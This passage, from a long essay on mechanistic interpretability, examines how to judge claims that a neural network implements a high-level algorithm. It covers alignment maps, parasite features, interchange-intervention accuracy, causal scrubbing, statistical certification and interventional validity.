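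Accuracy was 100 percent for untrained models of every size. The maps also succeeded, though less well, on the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An algorithm that solves the task can't be an exact abstraction of a network that doesn't, because when the base and the source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing and the network gives its own wrong answer. A random sample rarely contains such pairs, so the measured accuracy can still be perfect. Checking that the network solves the task would be enough to reject these claims, but it wouldn't rule out a wrong algorithm for a trained network that does solve it.

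How complex a map had to be was more informative than how accurate it was. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. A reversible map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly as the model's own performance improved. A natural interpretation is that the map had to do less of the task as the model learned it. When tested on names that weren't used to train them, the maps failed on the untrained model but still worked on the trained one.

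### The case for linear maps

The most common response in current work is to allow only linear maps, usually rotations. A rotation can't act as a lookup table because it applies the same linear transformation to every activation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses rotations and takes high interchange-intervention accuracy to mean that a network "faithfully" implements the hypothesis.

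A search limited to rotations can fail, which makes its successes more meaningful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for the carried digit in four-digit addition, in two versions of a language model. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version and 12.5 percent in the other.

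The evidence that networks encode variables linearly is extensive but hard to assess. Geiger and colleagues list successes with linear maps in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, games and grammar, but note that all this work assumes linearity, so it could hardly have found variables encoded in other ways. A better argument for linear encoding is that a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can read a linearly encoded value in one step. Neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb when they look for information that one brain region could easily read from another.

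Csordás and colleagues found a counterexample in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, so when a symbol occurred twice, both positions lay along the same line and no rotation could separate them. Li and colleagues found a non-linear encoding of the board in a network trained on the game Othello, but Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by describing the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Whether an encoding is linear can therefore depend on which high-level variables we look for.

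In large language models, the known exceptions are milder. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two coordinates instead of one, but a rotation can still isolate the plane containing the circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Rotations are therefore a reasonable first choice for language models, though it isn't safe to assume they are enough for networks in general.

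### Linear maps can also mislead

Even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding one unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but isn't connected to anything later in the network, so the subject's gender still has no effect on the verb.

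A rotation can make it seem otherwise, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model has a value for grammatical number that is −1 for every singular subject, and it writes "are" instead of "is" when this value is above zero. The extra unit is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". We rotate these two values by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to their sum and the other to their difference. Copying the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises the value for grammatical number by 3, half the difference between the extra unit's two values. The value goes from −1 to 2, and the model writes "The man are". We seem to have found a variable through which gender controls the verb.

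If the extra unit were only −1 or 1, the same rotation would raise the value for number to exactly 0, which isn't enough. A linear map that can also stretch the activations could raise it above 0. This agrees with the proofs by Sutter and colleagues, which need stricter conditions for rotations than for linear maps in general. Such a map needs only one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. When the two directions are unrelated in the network's own computation, Sutter and colleagues call the resulting variable a parasite feature.

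One search for parasite features in real models used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated a layer and then applied an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1b, such a map could make a subject's gender control the number of the verb. This example is harmless because nobody would propose it as an account of English grammar. It is also obviously flawed as an account of the model, which still writes "is" after "the woman" when there is no intervention.

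The second example is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a one from the ones column to the tens. A public benchmark for interpretability methods includes a proposed algorithm with a variable for this carry. Sutter and colleagues found this variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B with the slightly more flexible maps, where rotations had failed. Copying in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts.

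Three further results suggest that the model doesn't use this variable:

- They moved the model's activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. When they repeated this with genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
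- Removing both coordinates reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12 percent on average.
- Similar maps could use the information about the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, the three results together are strong evidence that the map connected information about the carry to an unrelated way of changing the answer. The failure of rotations to find the carry was a more accurate indication of how the model works than the later success, although it could have been taken as a reason to try more flexible maps.

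Restricting how much a map can stretch would help a little. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If we required this of both an alignment map and its inverse, only rotations and reflections would remain. That would exclude the maps used to find the carry, but not the 45-degree rotation in the verb example.

### Complexity, controls and outside knowledge

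Another response is to allow any map but penalize complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can memorize the answers instead of revealing what a network encodes. They proposed measuring how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels, reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, or counting the information needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on a solution, and they find no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity either.

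Reporting the whole trade-off is still better than reporting a single score. For the larger Pythia model, it would show that an eight-layer map succeeds before any training and that a rotation succeeds only after training. But the map that found the carry was almost as simple as a rotation, so a penalty for complexity would have barely affected it.

As a control, researchers can run the same search, with the same kind of map and the same amount of data, on a copy of the network with random weights. Only the improvement over this control is evidence about what the network has learned. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues ran such a check for rotations on the equality task. Accuracy was no better than chance in small random networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. A rotation can therefore reach higher accuracy in a larger network even without training,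 so the control needs to be the same size as the network under study.

Comparing the model with an untrained copy catches maps that do the task by themselves, but it can miss parasite features. A model has to learn English before it has a direction that switches verbs between singular and plural, so the untrained copy may well fail where the trained model passes. That difference shows that training produced something the map can use, but not that the network uses it the way the map does.

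Knowledge from outside interpretability could also restrict the choice of map. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps that fit the rules linguists use to describe a language. In Turkish, for example, "kitap" plus the suffix "-da" becomes "kitapta". Researchers would look for an internal feature that corresponds to such a rule, switch it on or off, and check whether the model produces the form the rule predicts. The proposal has no results so far.

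Outside knowledge about a task can exclude implausible hypotheses. For example, linguistics would rule out a variable by which a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. But a network needn't solve a task the way a textbook describes. Arithmetic gives us good reason to expect a carry variable, yet the carry in Llama still seems to be a parasite feature.

### Implementing without explaining

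Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem as they do to the contrast circuit. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm for its task, since a suitable map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they hold that not all of these implementations explain what the network does. An explanation can help us predict how the network will respond to new inputs or change with further training only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something "native to how the system works".

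This position is consistent, and it usefully separates two questions that researchers often conflate. However, the control that the theorem guarantees is less impressive than it sounds, because the person intervening could get the same results by running the algorithm on a separate computer and writing its answer directly into the network's output. We wouldn't say that this gave them control over the network's intermediate steps.

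The position also changes what it means to say that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers who say that a network "truly implements" the equality circuit mean to rule out other algorithms. But under the minimal definition with unrestricted maps, their claim is compatible with every algorithm that solves the task. To express what they mean, they have to specify which maps are permitted or claim that the algorithm explains the network's behavior, and either claim needs more support than a high score.

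### What an inferentialist can accept

A realist can say that the right map is the one that picks out the network's real variables. Inferentialists justify talk of a network's variables by the inferences that such talk supports, so they can't appeal to real variables to choose between maps. They can still use most of the restrictions on maps, though sometimes for different reasons.

Complexity limits and untrained controls are acceptable because they are rules about evidence. They make it harder for a wrong hypothesis to pass, and they don't presuppose which variables the network has. Outside knowledge is also acceptable if researchers use it to justify their choice before they see the scores. In Khalifa and colleagues' terms, such knowledge supports the characterization.

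Whether an inferentialist can require the map to be linear depends on the justification. Researchers often appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information linearly. An inferentialist can't assume this, because it is a claim about how the network's own variables are stored. They can instead use the argument from weighted sums, which relies only on the arithmetic that a layer is known to perform. That argument supports a rule that the map should do no more than the next layer could do in one step.

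The distinction between implementing and explaining suits an inferentialist if explaining means supporting further inferences. The requirement that variables be native to the system sounds more realist, as does Sutter and colleagues' description of parasite features as joining causally unrelated directions. Both can be restated as predictions. If Llama used the proposed carry when adding, removing it should make the model noticeably worse at addition, and sums with a carry should already lie where the model gives the larger answer. Neither prediction held, so an inferentialist can reject the carry if the field's norms require researchers to test such predictions as well as the effects of swapping values.

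## How close an approximate description must be

Trained networks almost never satisfy the definition of causal abstraction exactly, even under a sensible alignment map, so researchers usually claim that an algorithm describes a network approximately. This could mean that the algorithm's predictions are never far wrong, that they are seldom wrong, or that the network still performs well after changes that shouldn't matter if the algorithm is right. The same network can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

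### The largest error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far wrong the high-level model can be. Exact abstraction requires two routes to a high-level outcome to agree: intervening on the network and then translating, or translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. Beckers and colleagues choose a distance D between high-level states and use it to compare the two results. For an input x and an intervention i, the error is

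D(τ(Run(L, x, i)), Run(H, x, ω(i))).

The distance between the two models is the largest such error over all inputs and all allowed interventions. If the network's inputs can be paired with the high-level model's inputs in several ways, the definition uses the pairing that makes the largest error smallest. H is an approximate abstraction of L with tolerance α if this distance is at most α. When α is 0, the definition reduces to the τ-abstraction of Beckers and Halpern.

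Suppose a network adds three numbers, and after every intervention its output is within 0.2 of the high-level model's prediction. If D compares only the outputs, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance 0.2. A single intervention that put the output off by 7 would raise the distance to 7, even if that intervention were rare.

The definition lets the researcher choose the distance D. Beckers and colleagues imagine a model of people whose variables include gender and height. A researcher who doesn't care about gender can give errors about it a weight of zero. If outputs are yes-or-no answers, every wrong answer has the same distance, say 1, so the largest error is 1 whether the description fails in one case out of a million or in all of them. The largest error is therefore most informative when an output can be slightly wrong.

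Small errors in a network's activations can become large errors in its answers. The hand-built equality network outputs 0.01 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so a copy whose output was 0.01 too low would always answer "yes". Beckers and colleagues prove that translating a low-level error to the high level multiplies it by at most k, the largest ratio of high-level error to low-level error. For this network, k is at least 100, because an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 1 in the answer.

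The worst case can also be too strict. Someone who sets a room's average temperature to 70°F need not worry about superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even though that would give the same average. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer a version that weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the one that carries out the high-level change. If the heater has a fan, for example, an even temperature is much more likely. This version averages the error over the low-level interventions and the outside conditions, but still takes the worst high-level intervention. Another version uses the probability that the error reaches a chosen size, which suits a researcher who worries only about serious mistakes.

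### The average over interventions

Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often the high-level model correctly predicts the network's output under an interchange intervention. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) presents it as one case of a general recipe with three parts: a measure of similarity between two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the similarities. For interchange-intervention accuracy, the similarity is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, every tested intervention has equal weight, and the statistic is the mean. Using the minimum instead gives a worst-case measure.

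An invented network shows how much the mean can hide. The high-level model is the one from the earlier adding example, in which S₁ is the sum of the first two numbers and w is the third. The network has a part for each of these variables. It also has a separate route from the inputs that produces spare copies, S₁′ and w′, and its output is

S₁ + w + (S₁ − S₁′)(w − w′).

On ordinary inputs the copies match the originals, so the product is zero and the sum is right. If we change only S₁ or only w, one of the brackets is still zero, and the network's output still matches the high-level model's. The outputs differ only if we change both. For example, if the base input is [1, 3, 5] and we copy in S₁ = 9 and w = 6 from the source input [4, 5, 6], the output should be 15, but the network gives 15 + 5 × 1 = 20.

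Suppose a researcher performs 1,000 interventions, of which 500 change only S₁, 450 change only w and 50 change both. The network agrees with the high-level model 950 times, so the accuracy is 95 percent, and all 50 failures occur when both variables change. If the researcher had tested the three kinds of change equally often, the accuracy would have been about 67 percent. Without any joint changes, it would have been 100 percent. For inputs from 0 to 9, the largest error is 162. It occurs when the base is [0, 0, 0] and the source is [9, 9, 9], where the network outputs 189 instead of 27.

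These failures are systematic, and only joint changes reveal the extra term in the network's rule. Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on any number of variables because variables sometimes act together. The researcher could report 100 percent on the 950 single changes and 0 percent on the 50 joint ones, which would be far more useful than reporting 95 percent overall.

### The score for doing nothing

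Accuracy also depends on how often an intervention should change the output. Suppose a researcher matches a high-level variable with a part of the network where swapping activations never changes the output. If the network solves the task and the high-level model predicts no change for 80 percent of the interventions, that part scores 80 percent.

In the hierarchical equality task, a part of the network that has no effect on the output could easily score well as a match for B₁. If we draw the objects at random from nine shapes, a pair matches one time in nine. The base and the source then agree about whether the first pair matches in 65 of 81 cases, or 80 percent. Copying B₁ from the source to the base should change nothing in those cases, so the idle part scores 80 percent. If half of the pairs match instead, it scores only 50 percent.

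One could rescale the accuracy so that the idle part scores 0 and a perfect part scores 1. With a baseline of 80 percent, an accuracy of 90 percent becomes 0.5. But two very different results can have the same rescaled score, as in this invented case with 1,000 interventions:

| | Output should stay the same (800) | Output should change (200) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 800 correct | 100 correct | 90% |
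| Part B | 700 correct | 200 correct | 90% |

Swapping part A's activations has the predicted effect only half the time. Swapping part B's always has that effect, but it also changes something that should have stayed the same. Reporting the two columns separately shows this difference.

A hypothesis can also score well because it gives very little information about how the model works. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. For each layer, they tested whether part of the layer held one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The hypothesis about the total scored 100 percent at every layer, including early layers where the model had not yet added anything. The part they swapped was large enough to carry everything the answer depends on, so swapping in its values from another input was bound to produce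 that input's answer. At several later layers, every more informative hypothesis was only partly accurate.

A high-level model without intermediate steps can't be wrong about them, and adding steps creates more chances for error. An accuracy of 95 percent therefore means little unless we know how much structure the hypothesis proposes, and for how many inputs. Pîslar and colleagues combine several high-level models, so that different inputs can have different intermediate steps and some inputs have none. Alongside accuracy, they report strength, the number of inputs for which the combined model proposes any intermediate step.

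### Performance preserved after scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety research organization, takes a different approach. Interchange interventions include changes that should alter the output, whereas scrubbing makes only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. To test the equality circuit, one would:

1. Run the network on an input, say one in which the first pair matches and the second doesn't.
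2. Replace the part matched with B₁ by its activations on a random input whose first pair also matches, and do the same for B₂ with an input whose second pair differs.
3. Replace the parts that the hypothesis ignores by their activations on random inputs.
4. Apply the same rules to the steps that lead up to B₁ and B₂, back to the input.
5. Repeat this for many inputs, and compare the network's average loss (the measure of error used in training) with its original loss.

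Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They scored performance on a scale where 100 percent is the network's original loss and 0 percent is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. The network kept 88 and 84 percent of its performance under two hypotheses, and 72 percent under a more specific one that combined their claims. They also studied how a two-layer language model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The model kept 35 percent of its performance under a simple hypothesis and 86 percent under a version that let information flow along more routes.

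These percentages are not comparable with interchange-intervention accuracy, because they are not shares of correct predictions. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, which gives them more chances to fail. A hypothesis on which every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it scores 100 percent by default. Errors can also cancel out, because the method compares averages. If the loss is 0.2 on one input and 0.6 on another, and scrubbing swaps the two, the average is still 0.4.

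Redwood Research acknowledges that its method, causal scrubbing, is inconsistent about tolerance. The method swaps activations only between inputs that are exactly alike according to the hypothesis, yet Redwood accepts hypotheses that lose some performance. Redwood also warns that the method may not reject a hypothesis that omits something important. For example, one part of a network may apply a rule of thumb while another part inhibits it. If the hypothesis omits the second part, scrubbing can exaggerate how much of the performance the rule of thumb explains.

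### Trying the measures on known systems

Researchers rarely know the true algorithm of a trained network, so they can't easily check whether a measure rejects false descriptions. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated systems whose correct high-level descriptions are known. In one, individual predators and prey follow simple rules, and the Lotka–Volterra equations describe their numbers. Others include a gas, several electronic circuits, the transistors of an early microprocessor, and a language-model-style network whose weights were compiled from a known program. The researchers matched each system to its high-level description by hand, then made a faulty version of each match.

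More than thirty measures were then tried. After rescaling, each was supposed to give a correct description an error of at most 0.10 and a faulty one an error of at least 0.15. Measures based on interventions separated correct descriptions from faulty ones most reliably. Measures based on matching outputs, or on the information in the system's internal states, often failed to separate them.

Six further experiments each contained a fault that was invisible in normal operation or appeared only under particular interventions. Méloux and colleagues ran each measure 100 times on the correct and faulty versions and tested whether the scores differed. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected the fault in only two of the six experiments, while their own measure, causal abstraction error, detected it in all six.

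Causal abstraction error is the average distance between the two routes to the high-level outcome. It can include intermediate variables as well as the output, and its interventions often change several variables at once. Some interventions also put random values into the parts that the description ignores, because ignoring a part implies that it has no effect. Without these random values, the measure missed two of the six faults. Random values would also expose the invented adding network, because putting them in the spare copies would change its answer even without an intervention on S₁ or w.

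In most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct description from a faulty one. The number depends on how often the fault shows. Méloux and colleagues compiled networks that rank the numbers in a list, and paired them with a description that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. This happens less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions required grew in proportion to the length. In general, if a fault shows in a proportion p of independent interventions, about 3/p interventions give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 60 interventions for the adding network, where p is 5 percent, and about 30,000 for a fault that shows once in 10,000 interventions.

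The results are good evidence that interchange-intervention accuracy misses some kinds of fault. They are weaker evidence that causal abstraction error would be reliable for language models, because the same researchers designed the measure and the tests, and every system had a clean description and a known mapping. The researchers also note that a sufficiently contrived mapping could still pass.

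### Sampling error and changing conditions

Even a good measure gives only an estimate when researchers test a sample of interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If researchers fix the number of interventions, n, in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is within

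√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. For 950 agreements in 1,000 interventions and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is between about 91 and 99 percent.

This calculation is invalid if researchers watch the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good. Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest kind has a margin of 9.5 points after 1,000 interventions, which would support only the claim that accuracy is at least 85.5 percent. A more elaborate kind adapts to how much the scores vary, and in most comparisons it needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions to certify the same claims. Researchers who report the best of several candidates also need wider intervals. With 20 candidates, each interval would need 99.75 percent confidence for all 20 to hold together with 95 percent confidence.

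Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Four compression techniques each reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256, 128 and 64, producing twelve smaller networks that served as high-level models of the original. An intervention swapped each retained unit or coordinate with a fixed probability. When that probability was 10 percent, the best compressed network agreed with the original 99.0 percent of the time, and 64 interventions were enough to certify an accuracy of at least 90 percent. When it was 50 percent, the same network agreed only 68.9 percent of the time, and none of the twelve could be certified at 90 percent.

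Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a claim of "99 percent fidelity" is incomplete without the swap rate. In a second experiment, Asiaee restored groups of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small after corrupting its input. This recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 percent of the model's normal preference for the right name. Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 90 percent for each group using about 100 to 120 runs, but says that such a certificate concerns the estimate and doesn't establish that the metric captures the mechanism.

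A certificate also applies only to the stated distribution of inputs, and a deployed network may receive inputs from a different distribution. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) presents a method for finding mappings that keep the error low when the outside conditions shift. The method considers every distribution of conditions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another, so adding 0.5 to every value gives a distance of 0.5. For each distribution, the method averages the error over interventions. It then chooses the mapping with the lowest average error under its worst distribution.

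Setting ε to 0 gives the usual method, which assumes that conditions stay the same. A larger ε gives a stronger guarantee but makes the requirements on the mapping stricter. Felekis and colleagues prove bounds on the worst-case error and give guidance on choosing ε, for causal models with additive noise and for linear mappings. Their bounds don't apply directly to a language model, where it is unclear how to measure the distance between the prompts researchers tested and the prompts people will type. But researchers can still state how different the inputs may be before a claim about a language model stops applying.

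### When a simpler model errs

Suppose a network solves the hierarchical equality task, except that when the second pair is a pentagon followed by a hexagon, it treats the two shapes as equal and gives the wrong answer. The equality circuit describes the network incorrectly in this case. A modified circuit, in which B₂ also outputs 1 for a pentagon followed by a hexagon, describes it correctly in every case. Geiger and colleagues discuss a case like this. On their definition, the network strictly implements only the modified circuit, but they ask whether the original might still be the better explanation.

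The answer affects what we say the network represents. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from Jacqueline Harding, one of the paper's authors, for when a part R of a system represents a property P in a task:

- **Information.** R carries information about P.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** R can misrepresent P.

Let R be the part matched with B₂, and P the property that the second pair matches. With nine shapes, R is correct for 80 of the 81 possible second pairs, and the network relies on R for its answer, so the case meets the criteria of information and use. Under the original circuit, R misrepresents the pentagon and hexagon as matching, which explains the wrong answer. Under the modified circuit, R correctly indicates that the shapes either match or are a pentagon followed by a hexagon. If we always adjusted the high-level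 model to fit the network perfectly, we could never say that the network misrepresented anything.

Information can't determine which circuit to choose. *Use and usability* (2026) makes this point with the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. It observes that this person's internal state carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information gives no basis for calling the error a misrepresentation.

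*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against including misrepresentation among the criteria for representation. Harding includes it so that representation can explain success and misrepresentation can explain failure. The paper objects that neither explains anything alone. That objection may be right about representation in general, but someone who claims an approximate abstraction still has to decide which mismatches are the network's mistakes.

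Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the original circuit. First, if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the circuit is an ideal the network is moving toward. Second, simpler algorithms may better predict what the network will do next. We could test these reasons by training the network further, to see whether the mistake disappears while the rest of the computation stays the same, and by trying new shapes. If the network also confuses a hexagon with a heptagon, neither circuit is right, and a better one would count shapes as equal when they look alike enough.

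A simpler model can therefore be preferable even if it makes some errors, but simplicity alone doesn't justify using it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for understanding and controlling them. Physicists can also state conditions for applying it, such as that the gas must be in equilibrium. Similarly, someone who uses the original circuit and remembers the exception makes the same predictions about known cases as someone who uses the modified circuit. They differ only in their predictions for untested cases. If there were 30 exceptions with no pattern, the modified circuit would be little more than a table of results, but that wouldn't make the original circuit a good description.

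### Tolerance as a standard or an excuse

The user's purpose determines which interventions matter and how much error is acceptable. In the adding network with 95 percent accuracy, the high-level model may be good enough for someone who wants to change one variable at a time. It is useless for someone who plans to change both variables together, because all its predictions about those changes fail.

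The danger is that researchers can adjust the purpose after seeing the results. After finding the 50 failures, they might decide that joint changes were never of interest, or give the affected variable a weight of zero. Such an exclusion can be legitimate if the reason for it is unrelated to the failures. For example, no ordinary heater superheats one corner of a room and freezes the rest, so we can ignore that case without knowing what the model predicts for it. No such reason applies to the adding network, because changing both variables is as easy as changing one.

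A score is hard to interpret without a stated purpose. Some months after the causal scrubbing results, one of the researchers wrote in a comment on the post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The researcher proposed using the scrubbing score to search for explanations, but judging them by whether people can use them for another task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. The tolerance could then be the amount of error at which an explanation stops being useful for that task.

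Tolerance is a standard only if the description could have failed to meet it. Before testing, researchers should therefore fix:

- the alignment map, or the procedure for finding it
- the range of inputs and interventions, including how often several variables change together
- how to measure each error, and whether the claim is about the average or the worst case
- the largest acceptable error, and the score that an idle part would get
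- the number of interventions, or a valid rule for stopping early
- what evidence would show that a mismatch is the network's mistake.

Researchers who settle all this first and then find the 50 failures can still make a narrower claim, that the high-level model predicts the effects of changing one variable at a time. But because they used those results to narrow the claim, they should test it on new interventions.

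## Which changes to a network count as interventions on the model's variables

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the equality circuit predicts that setting B₁ to 0 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Suppose a researcher overwrites the activations that are supposed to hold B₁, and the network still answers "no". The circuit may be wrong, but the researcher could also say that the edit disturbed the comparison of the second pair and set B₂ to 1 as well. The circuit predicts "no" when B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1. The original prediction is therefore testable only once the researcher has settled which edits count as setting B₁ and nothing else. A tolerance for error doesn't settle this, because it applies only to edits already paired with interventions.

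### An experiment that can't fail

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue between two invented scientists, Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. They follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. He is sure that no hidden factor affects both, but he doesn't know which one causes the other. Two models fit his data equally well:

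- **A causes B.** A has mean 0 and variance 1, and B is A plus independent noise with variance 1.
- **B causes A.** B has mean 0 and variance 2, and A is half of B plus independent noise with variance 0.5.

Setting B to 5 should show whether A causes B or B causes A. If A causes B, this doesn't affect A, which keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. If B causes A, A's mean becomes 2.5 and its variance becomes 0.5.

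Sofia is certain that A causes B, and asks Omar to set B to 5. After his first attempt, B still varies, with a variance of 7, so Sofia fairly tells him to try again. Next, B is always 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A too, and that he should change only B. Finally, he gets B to always be 5 while A has mean 0 and variance 1. Sofia says her prediction was right.

Sofia's instruction had become "fix B at 5 without changing the distribution of A", so her prediction that the distribution of A would not change is true whichever quantity causes the other. A colleague who thinks that B causes A could treat Omar's last result in the same way, arguing that A should have had a mean of 2.5, so Omar must have interfered with A and should keep trying until the mean is 2.5. Both scientists can keep their models whatever Omar does. Sofia may be right that he accidentally changed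 A when it was always 1, but her only evidence for this is that her prediction failed.

### Interventional validity

Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the confusion by separating what people do in the world from what happens in a model. An action is anything someone can do to the system, such as putting patients on a diet or overwriting ten activations. Doing nothing also counts as an action. Each action produces a distribution of low-level measurements, and a representation is a set of quantities computed from those measurements, such as total cholesterol. The causal model has one variable for each quantity and matches the distribution of these quantities when nobody interferes.

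An interpretation then connects actions to the model's interventions. It assigns each action one intervention, several or none. A model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if, for every action a and every intervention d that the model covers,

if a counts as d, then World(a) = Model(d).

Here World(a) is the distribution of the quantities after the action, and Model(d) is the distribution the model predicts for the intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues state this for causal Bayesian networks, which use probabilities instead of exact rules, but they think the same considerations apply to models with exact rules. In a neural network, the distribution comes from varying the inputs.

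Because the definition includes an interpretation, a failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the model or the interpretation is wrong. Some interpretations also make validity uninformative. For example, every model is valid if no action counts as an intervention.

Describing the results afterwards is a much weaker achievement. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a model emulates a set of results if we can assign each action some intervention that reproduces its result, even one that changes every variable at once. Such a model always exists if every action changes something, and several exist if the system also has more than one quantity. Both of Omar's models emulate all his results, so emulation gives no reason to prefer either.

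### Four requirements and an impossibility result

Jørgensen and colleagues take it for granted that an action counts as setting a variable only if the variable really ends up as intended. Omar's first attempt fails this test. They then consider four further requirements on an interpretation:

- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
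- **D2.** An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- **D4.** An action doesn't count as an intervention if it makes quantities depend on each other in ways that the model's graph rules out.

All four sound reasonable, but together they allow only a circular interpretation, in which an action counts as an intervention exactly when it has the predicted result. (The theorem does not cover actions that change nothing.) Every model that fits the observations is then interventionally valid, and no experiment can refute any of them.

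To prove this, suppose some action counts as setting B to 5. By D4, its result respects the model's graph, so some intervention in the model reproduces that result exactly, if necessary by changing every variable's rule. We add this intervention to the ones we are considering. By D1, the action counts as the new intervention, and by D3, it still counts as setting B to 5. D2 then requires the model to predict the same result for both interventions, so the action's result must be the one the model predicts for setting B to 5.

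Sofia's reply to Omar uses the same reasoning. When A is always 1 and B is always 5, her model matches the result perfectly if he set both quantities. By D1, he did set both, and by D2, he can't also have set B alone.

### What each way out costs

A model can be refuted only under an interpretation that gives up at least one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five such interpretations:

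| Gives up | Actions that count as setting a variable | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Those that cut the variable off from its causes, if the other variables still vary with theirs | An action that cuts off one variable and partly alters the rule of another can refute a good model |
| D2 | Those that give the variable the right value, whatever else they change | An action that changes two variables at once can refute a good model |
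| D3 | Those with the predicted result or, if no intervention predicts it, the first suitable one on a ranked list | The verdict depends on which other interventions are under consideration |
| D4 | Those that leave the rules of other variables alone, even if they create new dependencies | No experiment can refute a model in which every pair of variables is directly connected |
| D1 and D2 | The simplest of the actions that give the variable the right value | Someone has to define simplicity |

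Giving up D1 can save a model from refutation. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, heart disease risk is a score whose average is twice a person's LDL minus their HDL, and a model treats total cholesterol as its only cause. The model predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. A diet that raises only LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, which refutes the model if the diet counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone. Under the circular interpretation, only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally count, and these raise the score by exactly 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol.

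Not every experiment is usable under this interpretation, though. A variable counts as untouched only if it still varies with its causes, and nothing can vary with a constant. So Omar can't, by holding B at 5, refute the model in which B causes A. He would have to shift B while still letting it vary.

If we give up D2 instead, the result in which A is always 1 and B is always 5 refutes both of Omar's models, even if one of them is right and he was merely careless. Jørgensen and colleagues also construct four actions that each change two variables in a coordinated way. Two models with opposite causal directions can emulate all four results, but under this interpretation, only the reverse of the model they used to generate the data is acceptable. Giving up D4 doesn't help Omar, because both of his models connect their only two variables. Jørgensen and colleagues include the interpretation that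 gives up D3 only to show that it is possible, and don't expect it to be useful.

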